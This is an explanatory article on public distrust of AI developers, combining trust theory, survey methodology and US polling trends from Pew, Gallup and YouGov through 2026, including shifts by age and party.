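# Public distrust of AI and how online debate shapes views of AI developers

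## What trust and distrust of AI mean, and how surveys measure them

Public distrust of artificial intelligence (AI) is the expectation, among part of a population, that AI systems will do harm or that the companies behind them will act in bad faith. Much of it concerns AI developers, the companies that build and release large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Pollsters have asked about AI for more than a decade, and respondents became far more familiar with the subject after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022. Over the same years, people have argued about the developers in forums and on social media, often with hostility. What the public thinks, what people post, and whether the posts change public opinion are separate questions, and each needs its own evidence.

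People can use AI chatbots without trusting the companies that develop AI. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American research organisation, surveyed 5,119 US adults. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported that 49% of them used AI chatbots and 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Because these shares add up to 108%, at least 8% of adults, or about one chatbot user in six, must belong to both groups. The real overlap is probably much larger.

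### Trust in whom, to do what

Trust usually has three parts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives in a formula from the political theorist Russell Hardin: A trusts B to do X. The question "Do you trust AI?" leaves out both B and X. Someone who uses ChatGPT every day may trust it to reword a letter but doubt that the company will keep the letter private. The same person may think the company's engineers are careful but its chief executive is reckless, or may resent an insurer that uses the system to sort claims but not resent the developer. They may also distrust the regulator, as 67% of Pew's respondents had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively.

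Using a thing is also weak evidence of trusting it. The standard definition of trust comes from a management research paper, *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995). It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that the party will do something important to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control it. Mayer and colleagues pointed out that people often cooperate without trust, because little is at stake, an outside power would punish a betrayal, or they have no alternative. Much chatbot use fits that description. The most common purpose is searching for information, and the user can often check the result. Among employed adults, 38% use chatbots for tasks at work, where the choice of tool may not be theirs. This explanation fits less well for the 42% of chatbot users who seek medical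 advice, since a wrong answer can harm them.

### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer and colleagues reduced a long list of reasons for trusting someone to three beliefs about them. *Ability* is competence in a particular domain, and it does not carry over to others. A developer that is very good at building a model to write working software may be poor at stopping that model from inventing a drug dosage. *Benevolence* is a wish to do good to the truster, apart from any profit in it. A user doubts a company's benevolence if they suspect it tunes its companion chatbot to keep lonely people talking whether or not the talk helps them, and making the chatbot more capable will not remove that doubt. *Integrity* is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable. A company gives evidence of integrity if it promises not to train its models on private conversations and keeps the promise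 when the data would be valuable. A firm that openly and consistently pursued profit above all else would still lack integrity in the eyes of anyone who rejected that principle.

Trust and distrust are beliefs about a company's trustworthiness, and they can be wrong. A company is trustworthy if it deserves trust, whatever people think of it.

The model describes one person's trust in another inside an organisation, so applying it to the public's trust in a technology company goes beyond its original scope, though some research supports doing so. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) reviews research on trust in regulators, scientists and industries that manage hazards, where the same grounds for trust appear under the names of expertise, concern for the public, and openness. The reasons Pew's non-users gave for avoiding chatbots also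 partly reflect these grounds. Doubt about the accuracy of the answers was a major reason for 45%, and this concerns ability. Concern about how their personal information would be used was a major reason for 54%, and this has more to do with motives and promises.

Distrust is an expectation of harm or bad faith, not just a lack of these beliefs. Someone who has never heard of xAI neither trusts nor distrusts it. Someone with low confidence in the company thinks it may well fall short and would not rely on it for anything important. Someone who distrusts it expects to be misled or harmed, and may withhold data, warn friends or support restrictions.

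Polls only partly separate these people. Pew's 59% consists of 38% who had "not too much" confidence in the companies and 21% who had none; another 6% were not sure. Some of the 59% distrust the companies in the strict sense, probably more in the 21% than in the 38%, but respondents could answer "none" because they think the companies are malicious or merely because they think them incompetent. The "not sure" option does keep people without an opinion out of the count. When Pew asked about AI's effect on society, 50% of those who had heard nothing at all about AI were not sure, against 8% of those who had heard a lot.

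### Whether more trust is the aim

Low public confidence in a survey may be justified. In her 2013 talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill called the aim of more trust "stupid", noting that the customers of the fraudulent financier Bernard Madoff trusted him and lost their savings. She argued that people should trust only the trustworthy, which means judging whether a given party is competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. In her view, companies and officials cannot rebuild trust, because other people give it, but they can be trustworthy and provide usable evidence of it. Ideally, they do this by making themselves vulnerable in turn, as a shop does when it takes back socks without asking questions.

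O'Neill also thought polls were poor guides to trust, because sensible people asked whether they trust fishmongers would reply "To do what?", and a generic question doesn't allow that reply. This objection applies fully to a question such as "Do you trust AI companies?" but less to Pew's, which named a task. But Pew's wording covers US companies that "develop and use" AI, so respondents must give one answer for both a frontier laboratory and a bank with a bad customer-service bot.

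### How easily trust is lost

The best-known claim about how trust changes is the psychologist Paul Slovic's asymmetry principle, that trust is easier to destroy than to create (*Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, 1993). Slovic and colleagues gave participants 45 hypothetical pieces of news about a nuclear power plant, some good (the plant keeps careful records) and some bad (employees falsified the records), and asked how far each would raise or lower their trust in the management. Eiser and White re-analysed the answers on a scale running seven points in each direction and found that the bad news lowered trust by 4.73 points on average, while the good news raised it by 3.07. Slovic suggested that bad events, such as an accident or a lie, tend to be sharp and visible, while good ones, such as a day of safe operation, are indistinct and go unreported.

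Eiser and White objected that nuclear power is a special case, because many people already disliked it and people accept news more readily when it fits what they believe. To test this, they attributed the same 12 events, six good and six bad, either to the nuclear industry or to the pharmaceutical industry, which their participants viewed less negatively. Bad news again moved trust more than good news for the nuclear industry, but good news moved it more for the pharmaceutical industry.

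The kind of news also mattered in a further study of nuclear plants, where single bad events moved trust nearly twice as far as single good ones, but good policies moved it about as far as bad policies did (1.69 points against 1.68, on a shorter scale). Prior attitudes can also outlast a catastrophe. Eiser and two colleagues had surveyed people about nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl accident of 1986, and they surveyed the same people again afterwards. Opinion had moved modestly against nuclear power, but people's earlier attitudes still predicted their later ones well.

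According to this criticism, bad news affects trust most when people already think badly of the industry. That qualifies Slovic's finding but doesn't overturn it in the cases he studied. In *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) questioned 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food and also found that negative events had a greater impact on trust than positive ones. If the condition applies to AI, developers are in a similar position to the nuclear industry, since most Americans start with low confidence in them. This is an extrapolation, based mostly on people's guesses about how they would react to hypothetical events.

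### What the questions ask

Four kinds of question produce most of the headline numbers about AI, and they are easy to confuse.

A *favourability* question asks whether the respondent has a good or bad opinion of something, such as Google or AI in general. It is quick and allows comparison between companies, but it doesn't ask for the reason behind the opinion or specify a task. A *concern* question asks how worried the respondent is, often about a list of outcomes. In *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) asked people how "concerned or worried" they were about eight possible results of AI development. Such a question doesn't measure hope, so someone with a high score may still think AI will do more good than harm. An *expected-impact* question asks what balance of good and harm the respondent expects. A *confidence* question asks whether a named party will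 do a named thing well. It comes closest to measuring trust, but it measures whether respondents think the party is trustworthy, not whether they would depend on it. The same person could like Google, worry a great deal about jobs, expect AI to do equal good and harm, and have no confidence in the companies, without contradiction.

The answer options matter as much as the question. Pew found that 40% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% expected a positive one, while 31% chose "equally positive and negative". A pollster who left that option out would push those people to one side or the other, and could report a negative majority even though opinions were the same.

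Small changes in wording can make survey results harder to compare over time. In 2024, Pew asked whether people had *ever used* a chatbot, and 33% said yes. In 2026, the question was whether they *ever use* one, and 49% said yes. The older wording also counts people who tried a chatbot once and gave up, so use has, if anything, grown by more than the 16-point difference between the two figures.

Most surveys also measure only part of people's attitudes toward AI. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) drew on a database of about 1,800 questions from 218 studies and found that the great majority were about what people think of AI, while far fewer were about how they feel about it or what they do.

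### Samples and margins of error

In a probability sample, the pollster draws respondents at random from the population. Pew mails invitations to randomly selected home addresses and asks the adult with the next birthday in each household to join a standing panel. It then draws a sample from the panel for each survey. Because selection is random, the pollster can calculate how much the result is likely to differ from the true population figure by chance alone. For a simple random sample, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of respondents and p is the share giving an answer. The margin is widest when p is one half, so pollsters usually quote that case. For Pew's sample, this formula gives 1.96 × √(0.25/5,119), or about 1.4 percentage points.

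Pew published a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points, which is larger than a simple random sample of the same size would give, mainly because of weighting. Some groups answer less often than others, and Pew interviewed extra Asian adults to get more precise figures for them, so it gives some respondents more weight than others to make the sample match the population. Unequal weights make estimates less precise. A margin of 1.6 points means the 5,119 interviews carry about as much information as a simple random sample of 3,750.

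Figures for subgroups are less precise because the samples are smaller. The margin of error was 4.3 points for the 723 respondents aged 18 to 29. It was 10 points for the 127 people who had heard nothing about AI, so the share of that group who were "not sure", reported as 50%, could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Comparisons between groups combine the uncertainty of both. In the same survey, 37% of adults under 30 expected AI to affect them personally for the worse, against 30% of those aged 30 to 49, whose margin was 2.6 points. The margin on the gap is the square root of 4.3² + 2.6², or about 5 points, so the seven-point gap is probably real, but a four-point gap might well be chance.

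The published margin of error covers only sampling error. In Pew's recruitment surveys, 12% of those approached responded; 74% of those invited then joined the panel, 40% of the joiners were still active, and 87% of the members sampled completed this survey. Multiplying these rates gives a cumulative response rate of 3%. A low rate can bias the results if the people who take part differ in their opinions from those who do not, in ways that weighting misses. Gottfried and colleagues weighted on factors including age, education, party, past vote and frequency of internet use. The last of these matters because the survey was about chatbots and 96% of respondents took it online.

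Opt-in panels are made up of volunteers. The 1,330 adults whom Palm and colleagues surveyed in May 2024 came from a commercial panel matched to census figures for age, gender, education, region and race. The researchers called the sample "nationally representative" but stated that it was not a probability sample. Matching corrects only for the characteristics on the list. If people who take surveys online are also more willing to try new software, a panel with the right number of women and graduates will still overstate chatbot use, and the formula above does not account for that error. Opt-in panels are better suited to experiments. If a researcher randomly assigns volunteers to read different texts, the comparison between the groups is sound for those volunteers even if their average opinion differs from the nation's.

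### Framing and polarisation

Many such experiments study framing, which means presenting an issue so that some aspects stand out. Framing can change how people judge the issue. An article about a new AI model may focus on the diseases the model could help cure or the jobs it could end, and both versions may be accurate. Poll questions also frame issues. For example, "Should the government protect children from chatbots?" and "Should the government restrict what chatbots may say?" could describe the same bill.

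Polarisation has three meanings that writers often confuse. One is polarisation over issues, which is how far apart groups are in what they want or believe. By that measure, Democrats and Republicans in the US are not far apart on AI's effect on society. In Pew's survey, 43% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected the effect to be negative.

Affective polarisation is dislike between groups, and it can be strong even when their disagreement is small. For example, two people who both favour safety testing for AI models may despise each other because they defend different companies.

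Perceived polarisation is how divided people believe others to be. In the country as a whole, 31% of adults expect AI to do equal good and harm, and another 13% are not sure, but someone who reads about AI mainly in angry online threads may think everyone is either strongly for or against it.

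## Distrust of technology companies before ChatGPT

Americans turned against the technology industry several years before most of them had used a chatbot, so some of the distrust of AI may come from older grievances against the companies that now sell it. Some may instead be fear of AI itself, similar to the fear that people had of earlier technologies regardless of who owned them.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

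Before Slovic wrote about trust, he and his colleagues spent years studying why some hazards frighten people more than others. They asked students, members of the League of Women Voters, members of a business and community club, and professional risk assessors to judge the risk of thirty activities and technologies, including bicycles, X-rays, handguns and nuclear power. Students and League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while the risk assessors ranked it twentieth, largely because they judged risk by expected deaths per year.

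All four groups gave similar average ratings when they judged each item on nine characteristics, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily and whether the harm is immediate. Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of every scale. People saw its risks as involuntary, delayed, poorly understood, uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic.

Slovic's group found that many of these characteristics go together and reduce to two main dimensions. *Dread* combines a lack of control, the potential to kill many people at once, and a gut feeling of horror. *Unfamiliarity* combines newness, invisibility, delayed effects, and poor understanding by scientists or the people exposed. Nuclear power is high on both dimensions, while bicycles are low on both. Dread better predicts how risky the public considers a hazard and how strictly people want the government to regulate it.

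Genetically modified food is probably higher on unfamiliarity than on dread. Shoppers can't see or taste the modification, and any harm might take years to appear. But the disaster that opponents describe, altered genes spreading among wild plants, would be slow, unlike a nuclear meltdown. Poortinga and Pidgeon still found that bad news about modified food affected trust more than good news did, so a technology can be vulnerable to bad news even without the prospect of sudden mass death.

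Surveys designed for other purposes show roughly where AI stands. It seems to rank high on dread, because people worry about control. Katherine Ognyanova, a researcher quoted in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, said people are fairly comfortable giving AI a role in decisions but not the final call. Demand for regulation is a more indirect sign of dread. In YouGov's *Industry regulation* (2025), 50% of US adult citizens wanted "much more" regulation of AI, compared with 43% for firearms and 38% for pharmaceuticals. But the figure for pornography was 44%, so people can want strict rules out of moral disapproval as well as dread.

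It is harder to judge how unfamiliar AI is to the public. Half of American adults use chatbots, whereas hardly anyone has operated a nuclear reactor, and the direct benefit to users may offset some of their fear. Yet someone who asks a chatbot for recipes every week may not know how it produces them, or whether an insurer is using a similar system to assess their claim.

### The techlash

In the late 2010s, public and political opinion turned against large technology companies, a shift known as the techlash. The share of US adults who thought technology companies had a positive effect on the country fell from 71% in 2015 to 50% in July 2019, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans have become much less positive about tech companies’ impact*. The share with negative views rose from 17% to 33%. Views worsened in both parties. UPI (2019) reported that the positive share among Republicans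 dropped from 72% to 44%.

Journalists often date the techlash to the Cambridge Analytica affair of March 2018. About 270,000 Facebook users had installed a personality-quiz app that also collected data about their friends, up to 87 million people in all. The app's developer passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Facebook learned of this in 2015 but did not tell the people affected. Facebook's own rules at the time let apps collect friends' data, so nobody had needed to break in, although UPI called the affair a data breach. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, the affair gave people more reason to doubt Facebook's integrity and benevolence than its ability.

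Pew's comparison of 2015 with 2019 can't show how much of the fall the affair caused. People also had other complaints. In 2018, 55% said technology companies had too much power and influence, and 72% thought it likely that social media sites deliberately censored political views.

Pew Research Center's *From Businesses and Banks to Colleges and Churches* (2024) reported that 53% of respondents in January 2024 rated the effect of technology companies as positive and 44% as negative. Both shares were higher than in 2019, mainly because Pew had changed its method. In the 2019 telephone survey, 18% of respondents volunteered that the effect was neutral or mixed, or gave no opinion. In the 2024 online survey, nearly everyone picked a side. The method makes a large difference. Among Republicans in 2019, the positive share was 44% in the telephone survey and 58% in Pew's online panel. Among people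 who took a side, the positive share was about 60% in 2019 and 55% in 2024, so opinion probably did not recover much, if at all.

The online panel shows a second, more partisan decline. *Republicans increasingly critical of several major U.S. institutions* (Van Green, 2021) reported that the share of Republicans with a positive view of technology companies fell from 58% to 38% between 2019 and 2021, while Democrats became more positive. Facebook and Twitter suspended Trump's accounts in January 2021, which may have contributed. But Republicans' positive views of large corporations in general fell even further over the same period, by 24 points, so the decline was not limited to technology companies. By 2022, only about a quarter of each party thought large corporations had a positive effect, according to Pew Research Center's *Anti-corporate sentiment in U.S. is now widespread in both parties*.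 In 2024, technology companies were still viewed much more positively than large corporations.

Gallup, another polling organisation, has asked about confidence in "large technology companies" by telephone each June since 2020. Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026) lists the share with a great deal or quite a lot of confidence as 32% in 2020, then 29%, 26%, 26%, 27%, 24% and 20% in the years to 2026. Gallup has also asked about 14 core institutions, such as banks, the police and Congress, every year since 1993, and their average suggests that the fall for technology companies was not one long decline.

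| June of | Large technology companies | Average of 14 other institutions |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 32% | 36% |
| 2022 | 26% | 27% |
| 2024 | 27% | 28% |
| 2026 | 20% | 27% |

Confidence in technology companies fell less than average between 2020 and 2022, as the early pandemic's goodwill toward institutions wore off. Since 2024 it has dropped by seven points, while the average has barely changed. Chance alone would not easily produce a drop that large in samples of about 1,000. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* adds that the share with very little or no confidence in the companies rose from 32% to 41% in the past year, a jump not seen for any other institution on the list. Ludwig (2026), in *Key finding*, reported for Pew in December that few Americans have confidence in the companies' leaders to act in the public's best interests.

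### Opinion of AI before 2022

AI had a better reputation than technology companies for most of the period. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) provides the longest record, covering the *New York Times* from January 1986 to mid-2016. Fast and Horvitz searched more than three million articles for paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot" and found over 8,000. Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated its attitude to the future of AI on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic, and marked which of a list of hopes and fears it mentioned. Fast and Horvitz then averaged the attitude ratings and grouped the paragraphs by article.

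Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the thirty years. Coverage of both kinds grew steeply from late 2009, around the time interest in neural networks revived. In the late 1980s, the typical complaint was that AI had failed to deliver what was promised. By the 2010s that complaint had faded, and the share of AI articles that raised the fear of humans losing control of AI had more than tripled since the 1980s. Worry about jobs and hope for AI in medicine had also risen sharply.

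The figures for individual fears are less reliable than the overall balance. Only 231 paragraphs in the whole collection mentioned loss of control. Fast and Horvitz also counted a hope or fear as present if just one of the three workers marked it. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, it selected every relevant paragraph that any worker had found, but about one in five of those it selected did not express the concern. Requiring two workers to agree removed these errors but missed 41% of the true cases.

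A newspaper's tone may not measure public opinion. Fast and Horvitz used it as a proxy because no poll went back so far. They also trained a program on the labelled paragraphs and ran it on Reddit posts about AI from 2010 to 2015, where mentions of lost control followed a similar trend. Reddit users don't represent the public either, but their posts show the views of people outside the *Times*.

Polls from just before ChatGPT also found mixed but fairly warm opinions of AI. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Moessner and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries and is named after the four main themes in their responses. Most of the researchers worked at Google, which had a stake in the results. Morning Consult's *A Perspective of Americans' Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2021) found that 48% of 2,200 US adults surveyed in September 2021 thought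 the positives of wider AI use outweighed the negatives. Concern rose markedly after 2022.

### The inheritance argument

The journalist Sigal Samuel argued in 2023, in a passage that Mind Matters (2023) quoted, that the damage done by social media had taught Americans to distrust technology executives and to doubt that new technology is good by default. The Washington Times (2026) likewise attributed voters' scepticism about AI to their experience of the internet revolution. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

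1. Most people distrust the companies that run social media.
2. Some of those companies now make AI.
3. People judge a company's new products by its past conduct.
4. Therefore people distrust the AI that those companies make.

The evidence for the first step is good, if indirect. St. Aubin (2026) reported in *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much* that about seven in ten Americans think social media companies have too much power in politics. The second step is plainly true of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The third is plausible when people doubt a company's integrity. Skill at running a social network is weak evidence of skill at building a language model, but a company that was careless with people's friend lists might well be careless with their conversations.

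Even if this explanation is correct, it covers only some developers. It can account for distrust of AI in general only if people also drew a lesson about the whole industry and applied it to companies such as Anthropic that have never run a social network.

The usual evidence for the company-by-company argument is the 2024 Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly reputation ranking of the most visible companies in the US. Axios' *Americans don't trust social media companies with AI* (2024) reported that the chipmaker Nvidia scored 81.2, Google's parent Alphabet 77.6, Microsoft 77.5 and OpenAI 71.8. The companies best known for social media scored much lower, with TikTok's owner ByteDance at 60.7, Meta at 59.6 and X, formerly Twitter, at 58.8.

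Despite the headline, these scores measure overall reputation, not trust with AI. They support the claim that people hold social media companies in low regard, but respondents weren't asked whether they would trust Meta's chatbot less than an identical one from Microsoft. The scores also depend on what a company is best known for, since Alphabet did well although it owns YouTube. Axios' *X vs. Nvidia* pointed out that most consumers don't use Nvidia's products directly and couldn't say what they do, so a high score may partly reflect a lack of bad experiences. An experiment that randomly attached different company names to the same AI product would be a far better test of trust with AI.

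In 2024, people rated the best-known chatbot company 12 points above Meta, so they did not view all AI developers the way they viewed social media companies. They still distinguished between developers in 2026, when Anthropic ranked 15th and OpenAI 68th (Axios, 2026).

Comparing technologies instead of companies gives a different picture. In early 2026 YouGov asked Americans about the effects of six technologies on society. Its *Technology and Its Effects poll results* give these shares, with "very" and "somewhat" added together:

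| Technology | Positive | Negative | Neither | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 76% | 5% | 15% | 3% |
| The internet | 66% | 16% | 16% | 2% |
| Smartphones | 61% | 21% | 15% | 2% |
| Television | 57% | 15% | 25% | 3% |
| AI | 29% | 44% | 21% | 7% |
| Social media | 26% | 53% | 19% | 2% |

Views of AI are close to views of social media and far from views of everything else, as the inheritance argument would predict. People gave similar answers about their own lives. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 30% said AI had been good for them and 35% said the same of social media, compared with 66% for smartphones.

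Low confidence in the technology industry evidently doesn't spread to everything it sells. Most people still think smartphones have done more good than harm, even though Apple and Google, two of the largest technology companies, make the software that runs nearly all of them. People may have judged social media and AI separately and disliked both, rather than carrying their distrust from one to the other.

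### What inheritance cannot explain

The timing also fits poorly with the idea that AI inherited the public's distrust of technology companies. The techlash was well under way by 2019, yet in 2021 nearly half of Americans still expected AI to do more good than harm. One explanation may be that people didn't associate AI with particular companies and executives until ChatGPT. If so, the people who most distrusted technology companies in 2021 should have turned against AI fastest afterwards. Only a survey that questioned the same people repeatedly could test this.

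Distrust of AI may also have spread to the technology industry and caused some of the fall in confidence that Gallup measured. The sharpest fall came after 2024, when the largest technology companies were putting AI into most of their products, and many respondents probably count OpenAI as a large technology company. Gallup did not ask for reasons, so this explanation is a guess, but it fits the dates better than a delayed reaction to Cambridge Analytica.

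Some fears about AI did not come from social media. Worry about losing control of AI was growing in the *Times* well before the 2018 scandal, and Facebook gave nobody a reason to expect that software would take their job. Support for more regulation is also higher for AI than for social media. In the 2025 YouGov survey, 71% wanted more regulation of AI, compared with 61% for social media, and 50% wanted "much more" regulation of AI, compared with 33% for social media. Yet in the 2026 survey, fewer people thought AI had been bad for society than thought social media had. The most likely explanation is that people judge social media by what it has already done and AI by what it might do, and dread would most affect judgments about the future.

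## How the public feels about AI, by question, country and age

Americans' worry about AI rose sharply in the year after ChatGPT appeared and has hardly changed since. Pew Research Center has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026, according to Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. The changes since 2023 are small enough to be chance.

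In that one year, the share who felt both equally fell from 46% to 36%, and the share who were more excited fell from 15% to 10%. The more excited share had been 18% in 2021 and was 9% by 2026. Roser (2026) notes in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* that Pew's 2021 question began with a short definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs", so that year's figures are slightly less comparable with the later ones.

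### Two sound surveys that disagree

In their joint survey, Bentley University and Gallup instead asked whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. The share answering "more harm" was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in May 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Pew's figure barely changed over the same period. Both organisations recruit their panels at random, and Gallup's 2026 sample had 3,270 people, so chance alone is unlikely to explain swings of eight or nine points.

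Pew asks how people feel about AI, while Gallup asks them to judge what it does. Someone might have found a chatbot useful at work in 2024 and noticed that none of the predicted disasters had happened. That person could have moved from "more harm" to "equal" in Gallup's survey and still told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about where the technology was going. This explanation is a guess, since neither trend question covers people's reasons.

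The middle answer was also more common in Gallup's survey, where 52% chose it in 2026, than in Pew's, where 37% did. Many of these people may hold no firm view, and a run of good or bad news could easily move them in or out of the "more harm" group.

Both series show little change from 2023 to 2026, though they moved differently in between. Pew's figure was 52% in both years, while Gallup's was 40% and then 39%. The Gallup series appears to show the public turning against AI only when the starting year is 2025 instead of 2023.

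The share of adults under 30 who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good was 30% in 2023, then 27%, 36% and 47% in later surveys. Adults under 30 make up about a fifth of the adult population, so this 17-point rise alone would have raised the national figure by more than three points. The national figure instead fell by one point, so the share among people aged 30 and over must have fallen by roughly five points on average.

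### What the wording changes

Roser, who founded the research site Our World in Data, compared five American surveys from 2026, by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac University, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos. Their questions about AI differed, but all five found more people negative than positive. He used only probability samples, noting that opt-in polls can mislead. In one opt-in poll, a fifth of American adults under 30 called the Holocaust a myth, but only 3% did so when Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel.

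Results vary more when polls with other methods and subjects are included. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported a poll in which the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked about the speed of AI development. NBC News asked for people's general view of AI. Navigator, a progressive polling project, asked a favourability question.

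| Poll in 2026 | Subject of the question | Favourable to AI | Unfavourable to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February | Effect on society over 20 years | 16% | 40% |
| Quinnipiac, March | Whether AI will do more good or more harm | 34% | 55% |
| Gallup, May | Whether AI does more good or more harm | 9% | 39% |
| YouGov, early 2026 | Effects on society | 29% | 44% |
| NBC News | General view of AI | 26% | 46% |
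| AP-NORC, October | Speed of development | 8% (too slow) | 64% (too fast) |
| Navigator, October | Favourability | Even split | Even split |

Offering a middle answer seems to draw more people away from the positive answer than from the negative one. Quinnipiac's question had no "equal" option, and its positive share was 25 points higher than Gallup's, while its negative share was 16 points higher. If the two questions were otherwise equivalent, about six in ten people who would have chosen "equal" chose the positive answer when "equal" wasn't offered. The questions were not quite equivalent, because Quinnipiac interviewed by telephone and asked what AI will do, not what it does now. Still, the comparison suggests that some people who choose "equal" mildly approve of AI.

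That effect is too weak to explain Navigator's even split. Pew's February answers would produce an even split only if the 44% who were unsure or expected equal good and harm divided 34 to 10 in AI's favour. A likelier reason is that a favourability question makes people think of the product, while a question about society makes them think of AI's consequences. But NBC also asked for a general view and found clearly more negative views than positive ones, so differences in sampling and timing may also matter.

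Gallup's interviews before a worldwide survey support the idea that people picture a product when they think of AI. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, by Lau and Nugroho, describes interviews with 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Asked what AI meant, participants mostly talked about chatbots and left out search tools, smart home devices and the systems businesses use to make predictions. Some South Africans called all AI "ChatGPT".

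Gallup had drafted a question asking whether AI made people more hopeful or more worried about the future, but the same interviews showed why a choice between two feelings works badly. One Indian participant said she was 70% hopeful and 30% worried. A South African man was proud of ChatGPT, which he called his company's fifteenth employee, but was uneasy about jobs in his country and afraid that AI would learn people's weaknesses and kill them. A British participant had no personal worries but was worried for people starting their careers. Gallup replaced the question with separate yes-or-no questions about each emotion.

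Like the British participant, Americans distinguish between AI's effect on themselves and its effect on society. In Pew's February survey, Gottfried and colleagues found that 31% expected AI to affect them personally for the worse and 23% for the better. Negative answers led by eight points, compared with 24 points when the same people were asked about society.

Questions about how fast AI is advancing produce the largest majorities, and these have been stable. In February, 63% told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, almost the same as the 64% AP-NORC found in October. People can welcome a technology and still want it to arrive more slowly, so these answers don't measure dislike of AI.

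Strong feelings about AI are mostly negative. In the October Ipsos survey that Roser used, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good". In September, Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", and 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Roser concluded that 73% believe there is such a risk. That infers a lot from the answers, because the question itself brings up the danger, "somewhat concerned" is an easy answer to give, and people may worry about an outcome they think very unlikely.

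The gap between the parties also depends on how the question is worded. On Pew's question, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, a gap of seven points. When an Economist/YouGov poll in September asked how serious the risks of AI were, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans said very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). This gap of 24 points may mean that Republicans worry less intensely, not that far fewer of them worry.

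Favourable answers did not outnumber unfavourable ones in any of these polls, however the question was worded. This is a slightly weaker conclusion than the one in Roser's title. The size of the negative lead depends heavily on the question. Excluding the questions about speed, results range from a tie in Navigator's poll to more than five unfavourable answers for every favourable one in Pew's June survey.

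### Young adults

Pew's national figure has been flat since 2023 because changes among different age groups have cancelled out. These are the percentages who were more concerned than excited:

| Year | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
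| 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

Adults of all ages became more worried in 2023. After that, concern rose by another 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64. The older group moved to a middle position between concern and excitement, and only 8% of them were more excited than concerned in 2026.

Young adults are also among the heaviest users of AI. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, reported that 66% of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 61% of those aged 30 to 49, 42% of those aged 50 to 64 and 23% of those 65 and over. One in five adults under 30 had turned to a chatbot for emotional support or advice. But the amount of use can't explain why the youngest adults are more negative about AI. Daily use is about the same among adults under 30 (31%) and those aged 30 to 49 (34%), yet 48% of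 the younger group expected AI to harm society, compared with 39% of the older group.

Whether people under 30 are the most negative age group depends on the question. They are level with people over 65 on concern and excitement about AI. They stand out when Pew asks about AI's effect on society, which 48% of them expected to be negative, compared with 35% of over-65s. Part of that 13-point gap arises because 21% of over-65s were not sure, compared with 8% of under-30s. Among people who gave an opinion, the shares were 52% and 44%, a gap of eight points.

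Worry about jobs is the most plausible reason for the change among young people. The share of under-30s who told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Gallup asked young adults about the next 10 years and found that, in a single year, the share expecting AI to reduce jobs rose from 62% to 75%, while the share expecting it to create jobs fell from 14% to 5%.

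The other age groups fit this explanation fairly well. Belief in job losses rose 12 points among the under-30s, eight among those aged 30 to 49, five among those 65 and over and three among those aged 50 to 64. Changes in general concern over the same two years follow the same order: up 16 points, up four, no change and down nine. But four age groups are very few data points, and people who turn against AI could instead become more willing to believe bad forecasts about it. People aged 50 to 64 also became slightly more pessimistic about jobs but less concerned overall, so something else must have reassured them.

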